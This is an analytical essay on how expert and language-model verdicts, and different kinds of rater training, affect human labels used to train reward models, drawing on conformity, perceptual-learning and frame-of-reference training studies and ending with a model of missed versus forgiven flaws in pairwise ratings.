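An expert's verdict, unlike a hint about where to look, lets a rater choose correctly without finding the error herself. Developers can now get verdicts cheaply, because a language model can suggest a label for every item before a person looks at it.

Whether an expert's comment works as a hint or a verdict can depend on more than its wording. A pharmacist's verdict, "I'd call A unsafe," may work as a hint by prompting a careful rater to reread the answer and find out why. A hint can also reveal the verdict if the pharmacist gives one only for answers with a wrong dose.

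### Why a rater might agree with an expert

The expert is probably right, and that alone can have a large effect. Suppose that, in the drift-diffusion model, a rater's two bounds are 1 apart, her drift rate is 0.90 towards the right answer, and she starts halfway between the bounds. She will be right 71% of the time. If she thinks that an expert's verdicts are right with probability p, she should move her starting point towards the expert's answer by

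ln[p / (1 − p)] / (2 × 0.90)

For an expert who is right 60% of the time, this is 0.23, almost half the distance to the bound. For one who is right 71% of the time, it is 0.5, which puts the rater at the bound before she reads anything. So if the rater only wanted to be 71% certain, an expert no more accurate than she is can make reading pointless. A more conscientious rater would set her bounds further apart and use both the verdict and her own reading. Still, a verdict can reduce what a rater notices by giving her less reason to read.

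She may also go along with the expert because disagreeing is uncomfortable or might cost her work. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the lengths of lines after several of his confederates had given the same obviously wrong answer, and many people repeated it. PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) describes a replication by Franzen and Mader, who had expected that paying people for correct answers would eliminate the effect. Payment reduced the error rate, but only to 25%. The reduction suggests that some people had known the right answer but not given it. Those who still answered wrongly may have doubted their own eyes or cared more about fitting in than about the money. Franzen and Mader also tested political statements, which have no correct answer, and found that conformity averaged 38%. Deciding whether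 a chatbot is too preachy is more like judging a political statement than a line, because it is also a matter of opinion.

A verdict can also act as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. Similarly, a rater who sees that a pharmacist gave an answer 2 out of 5 may adjust upward only to 3, when she would have given it 4 on her own.

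A rater who learns that the expert's verdict is random should stop using it as information, but it may still anchor her rating. Pressure to agree with the expert should weaken if nobody can trace the rating to her. In ordinary rating work, information, anchoring and pressure probably operate together.

### Moving dots and other people's answers

Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren (2018), in *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, tried to separate information from pressure. They had 69 people judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Participants sat in the same room at separate screens, and the researchers made the task hard enough that each was right about 70% of the time. Two arrows over the dots supposedly showed two other participants' answers, but the researchers had made these up.

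On some trials the rule was to go along with the arrows, and on others it was to go against them. In one experiment, with 33 people, a correct answer that followed the rule earned the other players a cent. In the other, with 36 people, a wrong answer that broke the rule cost the other players a cent. Players earned a cent themselves for a correct answer, whatever the rule, so they had no selfish reason to follow it.

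When there was no rule, people's starting point moved towards the answer the arrows indicated, and Toelch and colleagues found no evidence of a change in drift rate. The rule to agree moved the starting point further, and the rule to disagree moved it back. The rule to disagree also lowered the drift rate, mainly when other players stood to lose money. *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children* gives the usual interpretation, which is that the starting point reflects the decision and the drift rate reflects how people process what they see. On that reading, the arrows mostly affected the decision. However, the arrows and dots appeared together, so people could only have started with a bias if they read the arrows first, which Toelch and colleagues did not measure.

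Germar, Albrecht and colleagues (2016), in *Social conformity is due to biased stimulus processing*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their analysis, other people's opinions biased how participants took in the stimulus, even on trials where they didn't conform. Germar and other colleagues had reported a similar result in 2014, from two experiments in which the drift rate changed but people's decision criteria did not.

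Toelch and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how useful the other players' answers were. In Germar's experiments, the others were right no more often than chance, so participants had no reason to shift their starting point, and only the wish to conform could affect them. But the arrows showing the other players' answers in Toelch and colleagues' experiment were hardly better. They agreed and were right on 40% of trials, agreed and were wrong on 30%, and disagreed on the rest, so they were right only 57% of the time when they agreed. Two independent players who are each right 70% of the time would be right in 84% of the cases where they agreed. Since participants got no feedback, they may well have thought the arrows were much more reliable than they were. The explanation could still be right, but only if the difference depends on how useful participants believed the others'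 answers were.

An expert's status might also affect how quickly raters respond. In *If you are good, I get better* (2014), people responded faster when they did a perceptual task with a superior player. In the researchers' model, most of this speedup came from non-decision time, the part of the response time not spent accumulating evidence.

### A lesson that lasted six weeks

None of this shows whether the influence lasts after the other person has gone. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested that in *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, using patterns of dots that ranged from radial (0°), like the spokes of a wheel, to concentric (90°), like ripples. On each training trial, people classified a pattern and rated their confidence, saw a choice presented as a partner's but made by a computer, and then classified a second pattern with the same angle.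 The simulated partner switched from answering "radial" to "concentric" at 45° for one group and at 60° for another.

After 450 trials, or about an hour and a half, the researchers tested participants without a partner. The table gives the angle at which participants were equally likely to choose either category.

| Training | People | Boundary before | Boundary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner with a boundary at 45° | 21 | 46.2° | 47.3° |
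| Partner with a boundary at 60° | 21 | 46.5° | 56.2° |
| No partner | 20 | 47.1° | 45.7° |
| Absent adviser with a boundary at 60° | 20 | 46.0° | 50.8° |

Only the people who saw choices based on the 60° boundary changed significantly. When 17 of those with a live partner came back six weeks later, their average boundary was still 55.8°. Zhan and colleagues argue that such a lasting change is a change in perception, because people who only wanted to be agreeable would have gone back to their old answers.

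This result is evidence that people weren't merely being polite. But they may also have learned where their partner put the boundary between the two names, and kept using it afterwards. A 50° pattern is a spiral, so neither "radial" nor "concentric" is obviously the right name for it. Someone can agree to call it radial without seeing it any differently, just as a rater can learn that her employer counts a missing disclaimer as harmful. The slope of people's responses, which measures how well they told the patterns apart, did not change significantly, so the result is as ambiguous as a change in c with no change in d′.

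Zhan and colleagues partly addressed this with 20 people who had first practised for 1,800 to 3,600 trials, hearing a sound after each error. They knew the correct boundary well, but their average boundary still moved about 5.6° towards their partner's. Ignorance of the rule is therefore a less likely explanation, though the participants could have concluded that the rule had changed.

Comparing the absent adviser with a live partner helps to separate the effect of information from that of social pressure. Participants who had an absent adviser believed that the choices came from somebody who had done the task earlier, and their boundary moved about half as far as it did with a live partner. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives, such as comparing oneself with the partner, but people may also pay more attention to the choices of somebody in the next room. Either explanation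 suggests that a verdict from a named colleague may influence raters more than the same verdict in a spreadsheet column.

### Why the models can disagree

Zhan and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model only to the second judgement on each training trial. The partner's choice affected both the starting point and the drift rate, and they concluded that the effect on drift mattered more. The evidence for this was strong in the group with the 60° partner, but in the group with the 45° partner, the probability that the effect on drift was larger was only 57%. Comparing the sizes of the two effects is also odd, because a starting point is a position and a drift rate is a speed.

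These results are compatible with those of Toelch and colleagues because the tasks differed. Toelch's players saw the arrows while judging the dots and had to combine the two in a single judgement. Zhan's participants made a judgement, learned that somebody disagreed, and then looked at a new pattern. They could reasonably look for what they might have missed the first time, which would change the evidence they gathered. Zhan and colleagues also let both parameters depend on the person's first answer and confidence, while Toelch and colleagues averaged over six models for each person. With about 20 people in each of Zhan's groups and 33 and 36 in Toelch's experiments, either team could have missed a modest effect on the other parameter.

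Drift rate can change for reasons other than perception. *Crowdsourcing punishment* used the same model for decisions about whether to punish somebody. There, people accumulate evidence about the value of punishment, and the group's preference is part of that evidence. A pharmacist's verdict could likewise change how much weight a rater gives a dose error.

### Labels suggested by a language model

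A verdict from a machine can also have a lasting effect. In *Social norm learning from non-human agents can induce a persistent perceptual bias*, Duderstadt, Mojzisch and Germar (2022) extended this research to norms that people learn from agents such as algorithms, robots and chatbots. *Human-AI Complementarity* gives more direct evidence about raters. Its fact-checking assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied too much on its labels.

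An overall gain in accuracy can hide what happens when a model's suggestion is wrong. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on their own and the model's suggestions are right 75% of the time. Each rater accepts the suggestion without checking half the time and judges independently the other half.

| | One rater is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 80% | 97% |
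| Suggestion is right | 90% | 99.7% |
| Suggestion is wrong | 40% | 29% |
| All items with suggestions | 77.5% | 82% |

A single rater loses only 2.5 points, which a small trial could easily miss, but the majority vote loses 15 because a wrong suggestion misleads several raters at once. These raters would also work faster, since half the time they don't read the item. If the model suggests "harmless" too often, they will also choose it too often, moving the distribution of labels towards the model's.

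Real raters may accept suggestions most readily when they are unsure. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, a partner's disagreement raised the chance that people changed their answer by 29 percentage points when their initial confidence was high and by 40 points when it was low. Relying more on a partner when unsure is sensible if the partner is competent, but it gives suggestions the most influence on difficult items, where a model may also be most likely to err.

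A rater's final confidence is a poor indicator of whether they deferred. When people disagreed with a partner, they were initially less confident on the trials where they later switched to the partner's answer. After switching, they were more confident than when they had kept their own answer. A developer who kept only high-confidence ratings could therefore keep many in which the rater had deferred.

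### What the Skywork comparison measures

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared assisted and unassisted labelling while building training data for a family of reward models. For each pair of answers, language models wrote notes on the kind of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain, along with a guideline for judging that pair. The models were apparently given the existing winner and loser, so a guideline could favour one answer without naming it. Human annotators then edited the notes and chose between the answers. The protocol allowed them to use search engines and language models, but not to rely entirely on a language model. To save time, the team also had language models mark responses as correct or incorrect in advance, starting with the objective pairs.

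So the annotators had both hints and verdicts. Liu and colleagues treated the annotators' choices as gold labels, had the same pairs relabelled in four ways, and measured how often the new labels matched the gold ones.

| Second labelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
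| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that combining people with language models works better than using either alone. But the gold labels came from people who had used language models, so the comparison favours assistance. The 81% is how often people without these tools reached the same label as people with them, and the tools could have caused some of the mismatches by misleading the people who used them. The last row has a further advantage because its labelled examples come from the gold set itself.

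The earlier example shows how large the problem could be. An unassisted rater would match an assisted rater's label 66.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a second assisted rater who sees the same suggestion. Assistance appears to add 8 points of agreement, more than the 6-point gap between the second and third rows for objective pairs, even though it makes raters less accurate in the example.

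The gap is only 1 point for subjective pairs, where one might expect such copying to be worse because people are less sure of themselves. This fits the idea that the tools mainly help people check facts and run code. But it also fits the copying explanation, because the language models' advance verdicts went first to the objective pairs, so both groups would have shared more suggestions on the pairs where the gap is larger.

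Another test in the same paper is more convincing because it doesn't use the gold labels as the standard. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, with a different level of help for each. Liu and colleagues then trained reward models on these labels and scored the models on outside benchmarks.

| Help for the annotators | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting reward model, before the new labels | 71.0 |
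| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 |
| Plus the language models' notes | 72.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The notes added 0.7 points to people's results, so that gain could largely reflect differences between the sets of pairs. The full protocol's advantage is too large to dismiss in the same way, so the protocol probably did make the labels more useful. However, the benchmarks aren't entirely independent of language models. One of them, RMB, started from GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked.

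The test also can't show which part of the protocol helped. An annotator can use a search engine to find out that the limit is 4 grams, but if a language model has already told her the answer is incorrect, she can enter the right label without learning the limit. Testing the search engine and the advance verdicts separately would show how much each contributed to the gain.

### Recording an answer before the verdict

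A developer can learn much more by asking raters for a judgement before they see the expert's. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2012) used this design in *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task*. People judged lines, saw the choices of four other group members, and immediately judged the same lines again. They were more likely to change their answer when the group disagreed with them. Without the first answer, someone who had agreed with the group all along would look the same as someone who gave in.

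The first judgements also provide labels that the verdict could not have influenced. If those labels are accurate 80% of the time and the later ones 77.5%, the developer knows the verdicts are making raters less accurate, which the later labels alone wouldn't show. Some raters will change their minds just because they have looked twice, so another group should judge the items twice with no verdict in between.

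The most informative version of the experiment would deliberately include some wrong verdicts. If raters who first disagreed with the expert switch 60% of the time whether the expert is right or wrong, they are deferring. If they switch 90% of the time when the expert is right and 20% when the expert is wrong, they are evidently checking, and the verdict has helped them find or understand what they had missed. Asking them for the answer's daily limit before and after they see the verdict would show whether it helped them find the information or understand it.

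This design probably underestimates how much a verdict influences raters who see it before reading. A rater who has already chosen an answer may be reluctant to change it, and she has read the text without knowing anyone else's opinion. If she had known from the start that the pharmacist approved of answer A, she might have skimmed it. A developer who plans to show suggestions before people read should therefore include a group that sees them before reading, and compare that group's hits and false alarms with those in the other raters' first judgements.

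## Does training teach raters to see more, or to score alike?

A hint or a verdict applies only to the answer being rated. Developers train raters so that the effect carries over to answers nobody has commented on. After training, a rater may find errors she used to miss, or she may notice no more than before but have learned what score the developer would give the answer.

### Practice with feedback

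Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement in the ability to tell things apart that comes from practice. Feedback after each attempt usually helps. The improvement is often narrow, so someone who has practised judging small tilts in nearly vertical lines may be little better at judging them in nearly horizontal ones.

People can also learn where to draw the line between two categories without getting better at telling things apart, as they did with a simulated partner in the dot-pattern experiment by Zhan and colleagues. But among the 20 people who first practised alone with feedback, the slope of the response curve rose from 0.12 to 0.18. If the curve is logistic, that means they would put a pattern 10° past the boundary in the right category 86% of the time, up from 77%.

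These people had at least four times as many trials as those who trained only with a partner, so the feedback may not explain the whole effect. They may also have learned to apply their boundary more consistently, which would make the curve steeper even if the patterns looked the same to them as before. Either way, they had learned to do more than shift the boundary.

### A minute's instruction on chicks

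The best-known example of training people where to look comes from hatcheries. Egg producers want to remove male chicks on the day they hatch, but the visible difference is in a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers look at it for about half a second and sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

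Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, turned much of this skill into a page of instructions. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture in an old article. They compared the circled parts and saw that male beads were convex and female ones flat or concave. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

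They then asked 36 students and staff with no experience to sort 18 pictures, telling them that half were male. People at one university spent about a minute reading where to find the bead and which shapes to look for, then sorted the same pictures again in a different order. People at another university sorted them again without instructions.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
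| Novices without instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals | 72% | |

A change in criterion can't explain the gain. If the novices did equally well on males and females, their d′ rose from about 0.53 to 1.99. When half the chicks are male, someone with a d′ of 0.53 can't get more than 60.5% right, whatever criterion she uses.

The instructed novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, so the novices were probably using the same feature as the professionals. All five professionals misclassified one female, perhaps because her bead looked convex from the angle of the photograph.

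The novices' higher score doesn't mean that a minute's reading made them better sexers than the professionals, because the pictures came from articles on rare and difficult types, and professionals can squeeze a live chick to make the shape clearer. The professionals estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, much of it spent learning rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would speed up this learning. A developer could similarly pair a short rule for common errors with a collection of unusual ones.

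It is less clear whether the instructions helped people notice the bead or interpret it. Most of the untrained novices seem to have assumed that a prominent bead meant a male, so they had seen it but were judging it by size. The instructions told them to judge by shape instead. Others may not have known where to look. The study could have separated these effects by telling one group only where the bead is and another only that a male's bead is rounder. For the paracetamol answer, the corresponding instructions are "find the daily limit" and "the limit is 4 grams".

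The experiment also doesn't show how well the lesson would transfer to new chicks or how long it would last, because people were tested only on the same 18 pictures, twice within minutes. Biederman and Shiffrar also gave the instructions to everyone at one university and nobody at the other, so the groups could have differed in other ways, although their similar scores on the first attempt make this less of a concern.

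Even these experts' reports didn't depend only on what they saw. They could hide a possible mistake by putting a doubtful chick in with the males, presumably because hatcheries discard the males and nobody would find out. A rater who knows which of her judgements the developer will check could learn a similar habit.

### When the clue keeps changing

Training people to spot AI-generated faces has worked much less well. Mitrevska and colleagues cite a large study by Nightingale and Farid in which people did no better than chance at telling generated faces from photographs. A training session on the small flaws that image generators leave helped very little.

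One likely reason is that a chick's anatomy provides a reliable clue, while a good generated face may not. Where the flaws are visible, people may not need training. Mitrevska and colleagues' untrained volunteers recognised a selected set of faces as AI-made, but most of those faces came from a pool that included images from fairly old generators. So Nightingale and Farid's result means that pointing out a kind of flaw helps only as long as generators produce it often enough for people to find, not that people can't learn to spot flaws in images.

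A course that teaches raters of text to spot one model's habits, such as inventing references with plausible titles, may be of little use when the next model makes different mistakes. A course on how to check a drug dose should stay useful for longer, because the safe limit for paracetamol doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer.

Developers also can't rely on raters to tell them whether they need more training. Mitrevska and colleagues describe another study of AI faces, by Miller and colleagues, in which the people who made the most errors were also the most confident.

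### How calibration works

Calibration is training that gets raters to apply a common standard. Typically, raters score the same examples separately, compare their scores with one another's and with reference scores that experts have agreed on, discuss the differences and try again. Industrial psychologists have studied a formal version of this since the early 1980s, because employers want managers to judge staff by the same standard. They call it frame-of-reference training. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, used a 45-minute version with these steps:

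1. The trainer tells raters that they will judge people on several separate qualities, such as leadership and sensitivity.
2. Raters read the rating scales while the trainer reads the definitions and score levels aloud.
3. The trainer describes behaviour at different levels, such as what would earn a 2 for leadership and what would earn a 4.
4. Raters watch a practice video and score the person in it.
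5. The trainer writes everyone's scores on a board, and the group discusses them.
6. The trainer gives the experts' scores and explains the reasons for them.

A developer could use practice answers instead of a video. One might be the friendly answer with the 8 grams, and the trainer would explain why it gets a 1 for accuracy however pleasant it is.

Psychologists developed the method after an earlier one, rater error training, had disappointed them. That training warned raters against giving everyone high scores and against the halo effect. According to Gorman's review of the literature, trained raters made fewer of these supposed errors but became less accurate. This is understandable, since some people are good at everything they are rated on, and a rater who has learned to avoid similar scores will mark them down for something.

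Frame-of-reference training has a better record. By Gorman's account, Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found that it raised rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations over control groups or no training. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and also concluded that the training improves accuracy.

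Weak comparison groups may have exaggerated these results. *Rater training*, an experiment that compared the parts of the method, argues that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made improvement easier to show. Repeated practice ratings still improved accuracy when compared with a stricter control group. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using the scale several times, which is cheaper to arrange than a discussion led by an expert.

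Training may help less when raters already share a standard. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them judge trainees' stitching and knot tying. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already agree on what a good knot looks like, although an experiment with 47 people could also have missed a moderate benefit. If prior agreement explains the result, calibration would probably help crowdworkers judging "appropriate tone" more than pharmacists judging doses.

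### Which errors does training remove?

A rater can be inaccurate because she is too harsh on everything or because she overlooked a serious mistake. The difference matters to a developer, but a single accuracy score can hide it. Many studies of rater training therefore use the psychologist Lee Cronbach's 1955 method, which divides a rater's error into four parts.

Let d_ij be the gap between a rater's score and the reference score for answer i on quality j. Let m be the average of all the gaps, a_i the average gap for answer i, and b_j the average gap for quality j. Then

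mean of d_ij² = m² + mean of (a_i − m)² + mean of (b_j − m)² + mean of (d_ij − a_i − b_j + m)²

The first term on the right, elevation, measures how harsh or generous the rater is overall. Differential elevation, the next term, is large if she is too generous to some answers and too harsh on others. Stereotype accuracy is large if she is too generous on some qualities and too harsh on others, for example if she always scores tone too high. Differential accuracy covers the remaining error, which includes misjudging what a particular answer is good or bad at. A higher value of any term means more error, even for the two terms with "accuracy" in their names.

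Two raters each score a friendly answer with a factual mistake and a plain answer without one. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy score, then the tone score.

| | Friendly answer with a mistake | Plain correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scores | 2, 5 | 5, 3 |
| Harsh rater | 1, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Rater who overlooks the mistake | 4, 5 | 5, 3 |

Both raters have a mean squared error of 1. The harsh rater's error is all elevation, and she still scores the correct answer higher, with an average of 3 against 2.5. The other rater's error splits evenly among the four terms, and she scores the answer with the mistake higher, with an average of 4.5 against 4. A course that corrected only harshness would greatly improve the first rater's accuracy without changing which answer either rater prefers.

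Gorman's averages show roughly what frame-of-reference training changed. He trained 73 students, while another 71 watched a general video about performance appraisal. All the students then watched four people each play a manager talking to a subordinate, and scored each manager on five qualities from 1 to 5. Experts had judged two of the managers mostly above average and two mostly below. The figures below combine the averages and standard deviations Gorman reports for each manager and quality.

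| | Experts | Trained students | Control students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the stronger managers | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.52 |
| Average for the weaker managers | 2.87 | 2.71 | 3.07 |
| Difference | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Spread among raters (standard deviation) | | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Typical error of one rater | | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Typical error of the group's average | | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The trained students scored more alike, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in one rater's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error), because the group's average score was hardly any closer to the experts' than before. A developer who averaged seven raters' scores would still benefit from the training, with an error of about 0.46 instead of 0.55, but the benefit shrinks as the number of raters grows.

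However, the training also helped the students tell stronger managers from weaker ones, besides making them agree. The control students scored the stronger managers only 0.45 points above the weaker ones, about half the experts' gap, while the trained students scored them 1.05 points higher. For the two women, the control students' averages were nearly equal (3.35 for the stronger and 3.24 for the weaker), while the trained students' averages were 3.76 and 3.03. The trained group's average didn't get closer to the experts', mainly because the trained students marked one weak manager about half a point too low. For a developer who asks raters which of two answers is better, telling strong from weak matters more than the exact scores.

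"Accuracy" here means agreement with reference scores that three trained graduate students settled on by discussion. Gorman's training taught students to use the same scales the way those experts did, so closeness to the experts' scores is a fair measure of whether the training worked, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about leadership.

Gorman also tested whether training changed how students thought about the behaviours. Students rated how similar the behaviours were in each of the 105 possible pairs of 15 behaviours. The trained students' ratings were closer to the experts' than the control students' were, and students whose ratings were closer to the experts' also scored the managers more accurately. This is evidence that trained raters organise behaviour differently, but it isn't good evidence that they notice more of it, because the trainer had just told them which behaviours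 go with which quality.

### More accurate scores without better observation

*The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback* (Cesare and Dickinson, 1995) is one of the most useful experiments for this question because it tested noticing and scoring separately in the same people. It divided 99 students into three groups. The control group got half an hour of basic instructions. The second group got about three and a half hours of frame-of-reference training. The third got the same training from a trainer who presented himself as an expert and, after a demonstration video, described aloud what he had observed and how he had reached his scores. Some students in each group also practised on one or three more videos.

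The next day, all the students watched seven people conduct role-play interviews with an employee. They scored each interviewer from 1 to 5 on problem analysis, problem solution and sensitivity, and marked on a checklist which behaviours they thought had occurred. Experts had already agreed on the right scores and on which behaviours had occurred, so Cesare and Dickinson could calculate d′ for the checklist.

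| | Average gap between scores and reference scores | d′ for behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| Frame-of-reference training | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| The same, with an expert thinking aloud | 0.20 | 1.37 |

Frame-of-reference training cut the average gap by more than half but left students no better at identifying what the interviewers had done. The experiment doesn't seem to have been too small to detect an improvement, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′, calculated from the published variances, runs from 0.14 in favour of the training to 0.12 against it. The three groups also didn't differ significantly in how readily they reported a behaviour.

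Part of the improvement in scores was just greater severity. Untrained students were too generous overall, but the average gap lets generosity to one interviewer cancel harshness to another. If the size of the error for each interviewer is averaged regardless of direction, it was 0.45 without training and 0.25 with it. Lowering every untrained score by the same quarter of a point would have reduced that error to 0.33, so a uniform change in severity could account for about 60% of the improvement. That part would not affect a choice between two interviewers. The rest was specific to particular interviewers. For example, students scored one interviewer 0.73 too high without training but only 0.13 too high with it.

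In the terms used for AI raters, this training seems to have changed weighting and report more than noticing. It appears to have taught the students how bad a behaviour was, or what number to give it, rather than how to spot behaviours they had been missing. This is somewhat surprising, because the training included a discussion of every item on the checklist. But the checklist doesn't measure noticing alone. Students also had to remember each behaviour and decide whether it matched the wording, so some could have noticed more without doing better on the checklist, because they forgot behaviours or misread items.

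Hearing an expert think aloud improved observation, but only modestly for about four hours of training. For someone with no bias either way, a rise in d′ from 1.17 to 1.37 means getting about 75% of the items right instead of 72%. It also didn't improve students' scores any more than ordinary frame-of-reference training did. Cesare and Dickinson suggest that trying to think like an expert may have overloaded the students. It's also possible that the extra behaviours they caught were too minor to change a score out of 5.

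The expert's commentary may not have been the only cause, since students in that group who practised also had to explain their own scores aloud. His status probably mattered less, because students in both trained groups thought the trainer was similarly knowledgeable. Developers could apply this by having a pharmacist work through an answer in front of raters ("I go to the dose first, then add up the day's total"), as well as giving them her score.

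Students' d′ doesn't seem to have risen steadily with the number of practice videos. Students who practised three times had a higher d′ than those who practised once (1.36 against 1.14), but the averages imply a d′ of about 1.22 for students who didn't practise. One practice video may have been worse than none, or the difference may be due to chance. More practice didn't make the scores significantly more accurate, which fits poorly with the benefit of repeated ratings that *Rater training* reports.

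### What trained raters remember

If training changes what raters take in, it might also change what they remember. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, predicted that a shared idea of good performance would help people recall behaviour as well as judge it. But training could also make recall worse. A trained rater might classify a manager as a "good leader" while watching, then remember the category and forget what the manager did. She might even remember things that good leaders typically do but this manager didn't.

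We can't distinguish these possibilities by counting what people recall, because trained raters might recognise more real behaviours and also falsely remember more that never occurred. A memory test for AI raters would need to include false items too, such as asking whether the paracetamol answer warned about liver disease when it didn't. A rater who had classed the answer as "thorough" might say yes.

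*Frame of reference rater training issues* reports that frame-of-reference training increased the number of behaviours people recalled without necessarily improving the quality of the recall. Adding behaviour observation training, which focuses on watching and recording what people do, did improve the quality. This fits Cesare and Dickinson's result. In both cases, people observed better when the training covered how to observe, while frame-of-reference training alone mostly taught them how to score.

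Day and Sulsky (1995) proposed in *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training and Information Configuration on Memory Organization* that raters may not need well-organised memories of behaviour to give accurate scores. They had 121 students watch videotaped managers, either one manager at a time or in a mixed order, then rate them and write down what they remembered. Frame-of-reference training and watching one manager at a time both made ratings more accurate, and both led students to recall behaviour manager by manager. But students who organised their memories this way were no more accurate than students who didn't.

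People could do this by forming a judgement as they watch and updating it with each new behaviour. They would then need to remember only their latest judgement when they enter a score. A rater reading a long answer could do the same. If so, when she can't say afterwards which sentence put her off, that is weak evidence that she missed it. If the developer asks her for a written explanation an hour later, she may reconstruct her reasons rather than remember them.

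Delays should affect these two ways of judging differently. Sulsky and Day (1994), in *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy Under Alternative Time Delays*, randomly assigned 150 students to frame-of-reference or minimal training and to one of three schedules. Some students did everything on the same day. Others watched the managers straight after training but rated them two days later, so they had to work from what they remembered, whether an overall judgement or particular behaviours. The rest waited two days after training, then watched and rated in one session, so they could judge as they watched if they still remembered the training.

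The effects of training varied with the delay and the measure of accuracy. Sulsky and Day interpret the results overall as support for the idea that trained raters sort people into categories. For developers, the design is at least a reason not to measure calibration only at the end of the training session. Raters normally judge each answer soon after reading it, but they may do so weeks after their training.

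### After the trainer has gone

After training, raters can depart from a standard because they forget it or because they take less care. Reid reported in 1970 that observers who recorded behaviour in 33 categories agreed with a reference standard at the end of their training, when they knew someone was checking. On the first day of secret checks, their agreement was 25 percentage points lower on average. People rarely forget that much overnight. More likely, the observers had watched more carefully, or kept closer to the expected answers, while they knew their scores would be compared. A developer who calibrates raters on items labelled as tests could see the same drop on real ones, so the reference items should be indistinguishable from the rest of the work.

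Zhan and colleagues' six-week follow-up showed that raters can also retain a standard well, even a wrong one. But in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment, training in regret did not carry over to a new game. Calibrating raters on medical answers may similarly fail to help them score legal ones. They might apply the same standard for a 3 without knowing where to look for errors.

A developer could test what a course teaches by randomly assigning raters to three groups. The first would only practise using the scale, the second would also see and discuss reference scores, and the third would do both and also watch an expert look for errors in several answers. All three would then judge new answers, some seeded with the kinds of error covered in the course and some with other kinds, on the same day and again a month later. If the discussion brings scores closer together but leaves d′ unchanged,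 the raters have learned the developer's standard. If the third group catches more errors of the kinds they studied, with no more false alarms, they have learned to find those errors or to recognise them, and asking them what dose an answer gave would help to show which of the two they had learned. Their results on the other kinds of error would show whether the training had made them more likely to miss those, as it did for the fingerprint analysts who had learned to ignore the thickness of a ridge.

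## Why does the difference matter for the trained model?

A rater who picks the friendly answer with the overdose may have missed the 8 grams, or she may have noticed it and thought it a minor fault. The reward model receives the same choice either way. But a developer who wants raters to choose differently needs to know which happened, because instructions that solve one problem can do almost nothing about the other. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how large the difference can be.

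### Missed flaws and forgiven ones

Suppose answer A leads answer B on style by s, on the scale of the reward model's scores, but A has a flaw and B doesn't. A rater notices the flaw with probability p, and if she notices it she takes w off A's score. Under the logistic formula that reward models use, the probability that she picks B is

P(B) = p·σ(w − s) + (1 − p)·σ(−s)

The first term covers raters who notice the flaw, and the second covers raters who see only the difference in style. The table uses s = 1.

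| | Raters who pick B | B's reward minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% notice the flaw, penalty of 3 | 39% | −0.44 |
| 20% notice the flaw, penalty of 6 | 41% | −0.35 |
| 80% notice the flaw, penalty of 3 | 76% | 1.14 |

Doubling the penalty hardly helps, because raters who notice the flaw already pick B 88% of the time and the penalty doesn't affect the 80% who miss it. B's share would have risen about as much if the developer had left the instructions alone and raters had clicked the wrong button on one choice in ten.

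Even an unlimited penalty would bring B's share only to 42%. For the reward model to favour B, more than half of the choices have to go to B, and however strict the instructions are, that requires

p > 1 − 1/(2σ(s))

With a style lead of 1, at least 32% of raters must notice the flaw for the reward model to favour B. With a lead of 3 the minimum is 48%, and it approaches 50% as the lead grows. So if A is much more attractive and most raters miss the flaw, no instruction about how seriously to take such flaws can make the reward model favour B. Stricter instructions can still help if they also prompt raters to look for the flaw, but then the gain comes from more raters noticing it.

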